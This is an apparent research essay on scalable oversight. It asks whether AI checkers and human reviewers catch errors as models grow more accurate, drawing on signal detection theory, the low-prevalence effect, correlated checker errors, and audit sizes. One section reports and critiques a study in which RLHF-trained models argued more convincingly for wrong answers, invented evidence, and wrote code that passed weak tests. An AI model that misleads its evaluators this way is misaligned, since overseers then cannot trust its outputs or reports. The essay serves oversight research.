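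To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. Wrong answers from more capable models contained these slips less often, as in the earlier example. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to exclude every answer with such a slip and check whether checkers then did equally badly on answers from weak and strong models.

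Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, so the questions could have caused the difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared detection rates only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once, with one randomly chosen wrong answer per model. The pattern still held. It also held for two checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, for the larger Qwen3-235B, and for two other wordings of the checker's instructions.

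Mistakes in the answer keys could still exaggerate the drop, because some of a strong model's "wrong" answers may be right. But if the checker catches 68% of Qwen3-32B's true errors and flags 5% of right answers, about four-fifths of the model's apparent errors would have to be right answers for the checker to flag only 17% of them. That seems far too many.

The checkers' greater leniency toward stronger models may matter more. They also flagged fewer of those models' right answers, so they were more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 15% of Llama's right answers and 2% of Qwen3-32B's. Signal detection theory implies that if it were as strict with Qwen3-32B as with Llama, it would catch about 53% of Qwen3-32B's errors. That is still lower than the 68% it caught for Llama, but the decline is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.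 In practice, though, a user given only a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to adjust, so the checker would still catch only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors.

Even at those rates, the stronger model may leave fewer undetected errors. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of Llama's errors and 83% of Qwen3-32B's, so Qwen3-32B leaves fewer undetected errors if its error rate is less than about 39% of Llama's. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o discard the answers it judged wrong, the accuracy gap between the weaker and stronger models usually narrowed but didn't close. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. Over whole subject areas, the checks mostly closed 30–50% of such gaps.

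Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar problem when they followed models through training. Three small commercial models rated each answer twice, first alone and then with the model's written justification. From the base to the final version of Tulu 3.1 8B, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 56 points, but the justifications became barely more helpful to the raters in judging answers correctly. After DPO, which trains on preferences, the justifications became less helpful on wrong answers. Of the wrong answers they had initially accepted, the raters rejected 60% after reading the justification, down from 72%.

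Zhu and colleagues suspect that DPO makes bad justifications more convincing. Training may also have fixed the errors that were easiest to recognise and left the rest unchanged. They also report that among seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the more accurate ones tended to give less helpful justifications. That comparison is less reliable because it used 200 questions per benchmark, so a model with 95% accuracy would give only ten wrong answers on each.

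### Do checkers improve as fast as errors become subtle?

These experiments keep the checkers fixed while the models being checked improve, and all of Zhou and colleagues' models are old by late 2026. A developer with a better model can also use a better checker. Among Zhou and colleagues' models, those that solved more problems were generally better at checking, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty.

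On hard mathematics problems, however, checking accuracy (averaged over right and wrong answers) levelled off at about 65%, even as the checkers became better solvers. Many checkers work by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, which fails when they can't solve it. When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, its reasoning contained a solving mistake in 39% of cases. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7B Qwen checker also shrank when the answers came from strong models, because both caught few of the errors.

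Whether detection gets better or worse depends on how fast checkers improve compared with how fast errors become subtle. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used solvers and checkers closer to the frontier of the time. They gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The mathematicians marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

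GPT-5 was the best checker overall, while weak checkers approved almost everything. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 79% of wrong steps and flagged 12% of correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of wrong steps and GPT-4.1 only 14%, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the correct ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, and its errors were the easiest to catch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions without any error. A more accurate model's errors are therefore not always harder to catch, even on the same kind of problem.

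Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own solutions. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly, and the researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would be correct about all the right ones and so match the solver's score without catching any errors. To beat that score, a checker only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones.

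A checker also has more trouble matching the solver's accuracy as errors become rarer. If 20% of steps are wrong, a checker that flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones judges 88% of all steps correctly, which beats the solver's 80%. If only 1% are wrong, the same checker judges 90% correctly, well below the solver's 99%.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 888 proofs that mathematicians had graded. The table shows how well seven of the models wrote undergraduate-level proofs and how well they checked the 888. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, uses signal detection theory to estimate how many flawed proofs each model would catch if it were just strict enough to flag 10% of valid ones.

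| Model | Own proofs correct | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 65% | 73% | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 38% | 4% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 71% | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 65% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 49% | 6% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 55% | 9% | 59% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27% | 39% | 5% | 54% |

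Much of a model's apparent advantage in finding errors may come from greater strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected about six times as many valid ones. If they were equally strict, the two would do about equally well, and the small Intern model would nearly match them. Kong and colleagues report that, on a set of doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49).

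Two features of the test make the comparison less certain. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which repeated checks by the Intern model disagreed, which removed the obviously good and bad ones. This probably lowered every detection rate and narrowed the differences between models. The detection rate also counts cases where a checker rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When they required the checker's explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's rate fell from 73% to 55%.

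GPT-5.5 seems to miss errors of kinds it rarely makes. Gaps in reasoning or structure accounted for 30% of its own failed proofs, but 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues infer that a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily notice it in someone else's work. That is plausible, but the 88% also depends on which errors were most common in the proofs they collected.

Checking can improve without a stronger model. Kong and colleagues trained the Intern model on about 2,000 proofs with expert comments and 1,200 repaired ones, then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only those that passed every time. On 94 proofs held back from training, it caught 85% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 21% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 caught 80% and wrongly flagged 37%. The sample is small, but this is encouraging evidence that training on real errors can make up for weaker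 general ability. Experts still have to find those errors first.

Better instructions also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid proofs, ranged from 77% for a 35B Qwen model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models mostly failed by accepting flawed proofs. Some repeated the flawed step and approved it, while others filled in a missing argument without mentioning the gap.

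Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit with a prompt that tells the checker to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. This was one of 12 prompts, each with a different approach to checking. Using all 12, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 errors at least once, whereas the strictest single prompt found 108. But individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of valid proofs, and the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same 140 errors. They also tried a more balanced set of prompts, accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks passed it. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on one collection from 76% to 85%.

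These findings don't establish whether checkers keep pace with the models they check. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to several generations of models, check each generation's errors with the best checker available at the time, and compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. The mathematics studies show that a checker's results depend heavily on its training, instructions and strictness, so a developer who uses the newest model as a checker without adjusting these may get much worse results than the model could achieve.

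### Errors that researchers plant

Finding and labelling natural errors is slow. Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions took more than 500 hours of expert work. A faster method is to insert errors into correct work, so that researchers can have as many as they want and know where each one is. Checkers often do extremely well on tests made this way.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each faulty recommendation broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the customer reviews shown to the models always included one that revealed the error. For example, the assistant recommended a restaurant as good for a tight budget, but a customer had complained of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors, depending on how much the assistant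 wrote about its supposed checks.

However, as those accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most suspicious overseer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Even so, in 98% of the catches across all five overseers, the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had actually broken, so most catches reflect genuine detection. Chen and colleagues say their result doesn't cover concealed errors.

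That limit applies to many planted errors. Researchers choose mistakes they can confirm, so the evidence against them is usually easy to find. A planted mistake also tends to conflict with the correct work around it, whereas a model that makes a natural mistake often makes the rest of its argument consistent with it. A natural mistake was also plausible enough for one model to make, so another model with similar training is more likely to accept it. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors partly because they may not resemble the ones models make. Researchers could plant very subtle errors, so planted errors aren't always easier to find, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can find natural ones.

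The difference between planted and natural errors could badly distort a safety estimate. If a model's error rate is 5% and a checker catches 99% of its errors, 0.05% of all answers are wrong and undetected. But if the 99% was measured on planted errors and the checker catches only half the natural ones, the true figure is 2.5%, 50 times as high.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, show that a method can detect planted errors but fail at a related task. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe trained on the model's internal activity distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the altered problems, it did no better than chance at predicting which ones would lead the model to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47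 and 0.53.

A monitor built on this probe would flag nearly every planted error without distinguishing the ones that mattered. This is less surprising given that the researchers trained the probe to recognise altered problems, not to predict failure. A probe trained on failures might do better. The experiment also tests detection from a model's own activity, so it doesn't measure how well a second model would detect the errors.

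### Errors that checkers share

A developer can add a second checker to catch errors the first one misses. If each catches half of all errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 25%. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing new and the pair still misses 50%.

For cases in between, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

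m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two checkers each miss half the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 32.5% of errors get past both, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. If each checker misses only 10%, 3.7% get past both, nearly four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Correlation therefore increases undetected errors by a larger factor when the checkers are better.

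*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for false claims that two models both accept. It cites a 2025 study by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, which found that models' mistakes are substantially correlated and become more so as the models become more capable. The study also found that a weaker model is less useful for training a stronger one when the two give similar answers. If models' mistakes keep becoming more correlated, each generation of checkers could be more accurate but less independent of the models it checks. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

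The overlap is greatest when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models to judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

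Repeating the same check may not reveal an error. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated checks were unanimous in 93% of cases. Critiques by a different model separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

A model can still find some of its own errors if it has new evidence or a narrower task. In *VeriHarness* (2026), the model compares several attempts at a task, investigates where they disagree, and looks up sources for particular claims. Zhu and colleagues also found that raters caught more errors when justifications were cross-checked against other attempts in mathematics, or fact-checked against outside sources for factual questions. Rewording the justifications or adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help.

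Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in using a checker from another developer to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7B to 405B parameters, on fixed lists of true and false claims. When they used one kind of probe to read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes more sense to test particular pairs than to choose by family.

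Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues' method instead uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false. Both models must accept a false claim at least this often.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so their answers are inconsistent and the method certifies the errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the method can't distinguish them from correct ones.

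On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The minimum that the method could certify was between 2% and 11%. Such a minimum can show that agreement between two models is unsafe to trust, but a low one isn't reassuring, because a model that never contradicts itself gives a minimum of zero however many errors it shares. Gorbett and colleagues point out that consistent models are the ones people would most want to use.

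## How well people catch errors that are rare and plausible

A person might catch errors that two similar models both accept, because she learned about the world differently. But her detection rate for one model may not carry over to the next. It can fall just because errors have become rarer, even if each one is as easy to spot as before.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have mostly used pictures to study how well people catch rare, plausible errors. People look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when few pictures contain one, now called the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

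Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap in data from an airport-screening game. Players missed 8% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Because these were different items, the rarest may also have been harder to see.

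Signal detection theory offers one explanation for why people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers. If errors become rare, she may want more evidence before she flags anything. She might then catch 65% of the errors and flag 1.5% of the right answers, even though she is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

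Missing most rare errors can even be sensible. If 1% of answers are wrong and a checker wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the theory implies that she should catch only about 30% of errors, because she would wrongly flag more than one right answer for each extra error she caught. This policy is bad only if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no clear effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished and that the true average is lower. If reviewing AI output works the same way, a detection rate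 may fall because reviewers flag errors less readily, even if the errors are no harder to recognise. Flagging as readily as before would then restore the detection rate.

When targets are rare, people also spend less time on a picture before deciding that it contains none, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked students' eyes as they searched groups of 24 letters for either of two rare targets. The students missed 32% of the targets. In 18% of the displays with a target, they never looked at it, and in another 14% they looked at it but didn't report it.

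People may also miss rare errors simply because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to such lapses. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because repeatedly hearing "correct, no target" teaches them how rare targets are. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and count more things as targets as clear examples disappear. Reviewers of AI output often get no immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how many errors they would miss. Judging an answer also takes knowledge that finding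 a letter does not, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Trust in the model

Rare errors are harder to catch, even when proofreading a human author's work. Automation bias is a separate problem. It is the tendency to assume that an answer is correct because a machine produced it, and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. This bias can affect how a person judges the very first answer she reads, before she knows how rare errors are. As a model improves, its errors become rarer and its users have better reasons to trust it, so both problems could grow at once.

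Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied trust in a setting where errors were common. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

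After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This is a poor reason for a non-expert to become more confident, because they may not know where to look for contradicting evidence. Recchia and colleagues interpret the increased confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

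Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Any errors they caught did no more than make up for the right answers they rejected. For example, to reach that accuracy, someone who rejected 10% of GPT-4's right answers would have had to reject 26% of its wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which had reported that people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone, on general-knowledge questions and on questions about long stories. In the transcripts for the general-knowledge questions, participants who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who didn't (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they hadn't consulted it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer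 when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

That strategy can be more accurate than either partner alone, even if nobody examines the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Together they are right 79% of the time, and she catches 30% of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues argue that this stops being useful oversight as models improve, but that depends on which errors remain. She will still catch 30% of a better model's errors if they are spread evenly across the questions she can and can't answer, but she will catch none if the model has learned everything she knows.

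The evidence for this strategy is indirect, since people may have had longer conversations about harder questions. The strategy also doesn't explain the success on the story questions, where participants had no time to read the whole story and conversation length made no clear difference.

### Errors that look right

A more capable model may also argue more persuasively for a wrong answer. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time by design. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and were less accurate when judging them. Because the error rate was fixed, the drop in accuracy was not due to errors becoming rarer.

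The best-known evidence that training can have this effect is two years old and comes from small models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two 7B models before and after RLHF. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own tests.

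| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

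In the first row, the readers' detection rate fell from 59% before the model was trained to 35% after, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the first two columns only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop isn't due to the remaining errors being on harder questions. Readers also became more likely to accept answers in general, which may explain part of the drop.

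After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. This is unsurprising, because the reward for programming only required a program to pass the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

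But accuracy barely changed, so these results don't show what happens when training makes a model more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code for the reading task cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In more than 85% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn more reward by sounding convincing.

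A rerun of one of the two reading setups used the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. The rerun didn't include the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors are easier or harder for people to catch.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers cut long inputs short, and that real evaluators often don't have time to check a long source. The second point is fair, but a reward model that never sees the passage is a more extreme case than an evaluator who is short of time. In the programming experiment, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect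 there. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that errors become more convincing when the reward can't identify right answers, but weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect.

A model's errors can also be hard to spot even when there is no sign that training made them harder to spot. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a model of about 3B parameters that Apple lets developers build into apps. Of 3,019 short answers to which the model gave a confidence of at least 80%, 2,161 were wrong. They trained two classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. The better classifier had an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

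The audit had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how many errors users catch. It shows that the style of an answer gives users almost no help in spotting errors, but they might still recognise an error from their own knowledge or look up the answer. The model is also far from accurate, so hard-to-spot errors aren't unique to strong models. Pandey and colleagues write that its errors were less detectable than those of three similar models, but their own figures show that errors from one of the three, Gemma, were slightly harder to detect (an AUROC of 0.542, against 0.548 with the same kind of classifier).

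Sampling the model several times worked much better than reading one answer closely. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and withheld the answer if the five disagreed, confident wrong answers fell from 57% of factual questions to 5%. But the model then answered only 28% of the questions, and nearly half of its right answers were withheld.

### How much of the improvement people lose

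Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%. With the older model, a reviewer caught 80% of errors and flagged 5% of correct answers. The table uses invented detection rates to show what could happen with the newer model. In the third row, she is as good as before at telling correct answers from errors but is more reluctant to flag answers. In the last row, the errors are also more plausible.

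| Per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers | Detection rate | Right answers flagged | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 200 | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Newer model, reviewer unchanged | 20 | 80% | 49 | 4 |
| Newer model, reviewer more reluctant to flag | 20 | 60% | 13 | 8 |
| Newer model, errors also more plausible | 20 | 40% | 13 | 12 |

The newer model makes a tenth as many errors as the older one, but the number the reviewer misses falls only to a fifth in the third row and to less than a third in the last. The newer model is still safer in every case, because it makes only 20 errors, while the reviewer missed 40 of the older model's.

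Because she is reluctant to flag answers, she misses four more errors per 1,000 answers. To catch those four, she would have to flag 36 more correct answers, or nine for each error. That may be worth doing for medical advice but not for film recommendations. Flagging more readily wouldn't fully solve the problem in the last row, where the errors are harder to recognise.

### Keeping reviewers alert

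Planting some errors can counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. Many airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues tested the idea by adding 50 displays with known targets to 150 ordinary ones. In their eye-tracking experiment, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the added displays and 68.0% without them, with no clear rise in false alarms.

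In another of their experiments, planting targets of only one type did not make people better at finding the other type. Planting targets also mainly changed where people looked. It cut the share of targets they never looked at from 18% to 13%, but had no clear effect on how often they looked at a target without reporting it. A reviewer who meets planted false citations might therefore check citations more carefully and still accept a plausible false assumption. Planting errors at this rate also adds a lot of work, since a quarter of everything people looked at was there only to keep them alert.

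Other tests have been less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven measures that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

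Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target did remove the effect, but it meant they picked an item in every display, even those without a target. When researchers then asked whether that item really was a target, the effect came back. A reviewer asked to name the most doubtful claim in each answer might likewise pick the sentence with the error and then decide that it is probably fine.

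An obvious remedy for misplaced trust is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Recchia and colleagues had all their participants do this, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped a little.

One study used a comparison group to test research guidance, in which GPT-4 suggested questions to investigate about its own answer. People with the guidance were right 73% of the time, against 74% without it, partly because many of the suggestions were unhelpful. When GPT-4 answered a question wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

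In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a model before answering, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. According to the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone.

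In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, cited in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read AI-written critiques pointing out specific problems than they did unaided. But the summaries were fairly simple, and readers could check each criticism against the source text. Checking a criticism is much harder when judging the flaw takes expertise.

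## What falling error rates mean for scalable oversight

A reviewer who catches a smaller share of a new model's errors may still be better off with it. That depends on how many errors get past her and how much each one costs. Over any period of use,

expected harm = number of answers × e × (1 − detection rate) × average cost of a missed error.

| | Answers | Error rate | Detection rate | Undetected errors | Cost of each | Expected harm |
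|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 200 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Newer model, same use | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Newer model, no review | 10,000 | 2% | 0% | 200 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Newer model, twice the use | 20,000 | 2% | 50% | 200 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Newer model, costlier mistakes | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |

The newer model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes a fifth as many, so its undetected error rate is half the older model's. That rate would rise to the older model's level only if every error went undetected, as happens when a company stops reviewing because the new model is so accurate.

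If a model's rate of undetected errors halves but customers use it twice as much, the total number of undetected errors stays the same. That may be worthwhile, because customers get twice as much work and each answer is more reliable. It is less worthwhile if one missed error could be a disaster, because the total then matters more than the rate.

The volume of work to check can grow quickly. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, reports that the machine learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. If AI use triples while the rate of undetected errors halves, the number of undetected errors rises by half.

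The cost in the formula is the average cost of a missed error, which can be far from the typical cost. If 99 missed errors cost $10 each and one costs $50,000, the average is about $510. People tend to give more reliable models more important work, so this average may rise as error rates fall.

### Long tasks

An agent may take thousands of steps to finish one job, so there are many chances for an error to go undetected. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, independently of the others, a job of n steps has a 1 − 0.999^n chance of containing at least one. For 1,000 steps, that is 63%. Halving the per-step rate lowers it to 39%, but at that lower rate a job of 2,000 steps is back at 63%. Keeping the chance below 5% over 1,000 steps requires an undetected error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

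Real jobs may go better than this. Later steps often expose earlier mistakes, as when a program crashes because of a misspelt name. If nine in ten of the errors that review misses are found before the job ends, the 63% falls to about 10%. Errors may also cluster, so an average of one per job could mean ten errors in every tenth job and none in the rest. But later steps can also build on a mistake, which makes it harder to undo.

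Stricter checking soon becomes impractical on long jobs. A checker that stops the agent on 1% of correct steps will needlessly interrupt a 1,000-step job about ten times.

### A budget for each action

When AI models aren't far beyond human ability, people are likely to lack the time to check every action more often than they meet an action no person could judge. Discussions of scalable oversight often concentrate on the second problem. An expert with several weeks to spare might find a hidden vulnerability in one code change, but she can't spend that long on each of 10,000 changes, so what she can catch depends on how much time she has for each one.

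A team with 1,000 hours a month to review 10,000 actions has six minutes for each. If a plain error takes five minutes to find and a subtle one takes two hours, the team will find the plain errors and miss all the subtle ones. It could instead spend two hours on each of 500 actions. It would find about 5% of the subtle errors if it chose those actions at random, or half if it had some signal that put half the subtle errors among the 500.

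On this view, an oversight method can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone understand something they couldn't understand before. A critique that cuts the search for a subtle error from two hours to twelve minutes lets the same team thoroughly examine 5,000 actions instead of 500. How soon the verdict arrives also matters, separately from the amount of work a review takes. An agent about to delete a database has to wait for a verdict, while a verdict that arrives a week later can still help with training or estimating the error rate.

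In mathematics, experts may have little time to check each result that AI models produce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results, which took its models an average of three hours each, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). If one expert needed a week to check each article, checking all of them would take about 14 years.

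As errors become rarer, finding each one takes more of a reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each answer and catches half of all errors. On average, she will work ten hours for each error she finds if 2% of answers are wrong, and 200 hours if 0.1% are wrong. A manager could easily conclude that the reviews have become a waste of money, even where a missed error would be very costly.

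### What rare errors do to training

Developers also train models on reviewers' verdicts, so as errors become rarer, a larger share of the penalties in training falls on correct answers. If 1% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, about two-thirds of the rejected answers are correct.

With enough data, a reviewer's random misjudgements average out, but systematic ones don't. If the reviewer tends to reject correct solutions that use an unfamiliar method, the model will learn during training to avoid that method.

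When a model is rarely wrong, even a perfect grader gives it little to learn from. GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same question, needs some attempts to be right and others wrong. If each of eight independent attempts is right 99% of the time, all eight will be right on about 92% of questions, and those questions add nothing to training. The same is true when all eight are wrong, which may happen if the model has a firm misconception.

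Developers can switch to harder questions, where errors are more common but graders are less reliable. They can also collect fewer but better verdicts. If stronger models learn more from each example, 500 two-hour verdicts may be more useful than 10,000 six-minute ones. But at a 1% error rate, 500 random answers contain only about five errors, so developers also need a way to find answers that are likely to be wrong.

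### How many answers an audit needs

Before a developer relaxes its reviews, it may want evidence that undetected errors are rarer than some limit. It can have experts fully audit a random sample of answers that have been through the normal checks. If the true rate of undetected errors is p, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. For this chance to be at most 5% when p equals the limit, n must be at least about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that undetected errors are below 1 in 10,000, the experts must audit about 30,000 answers and find no errors.

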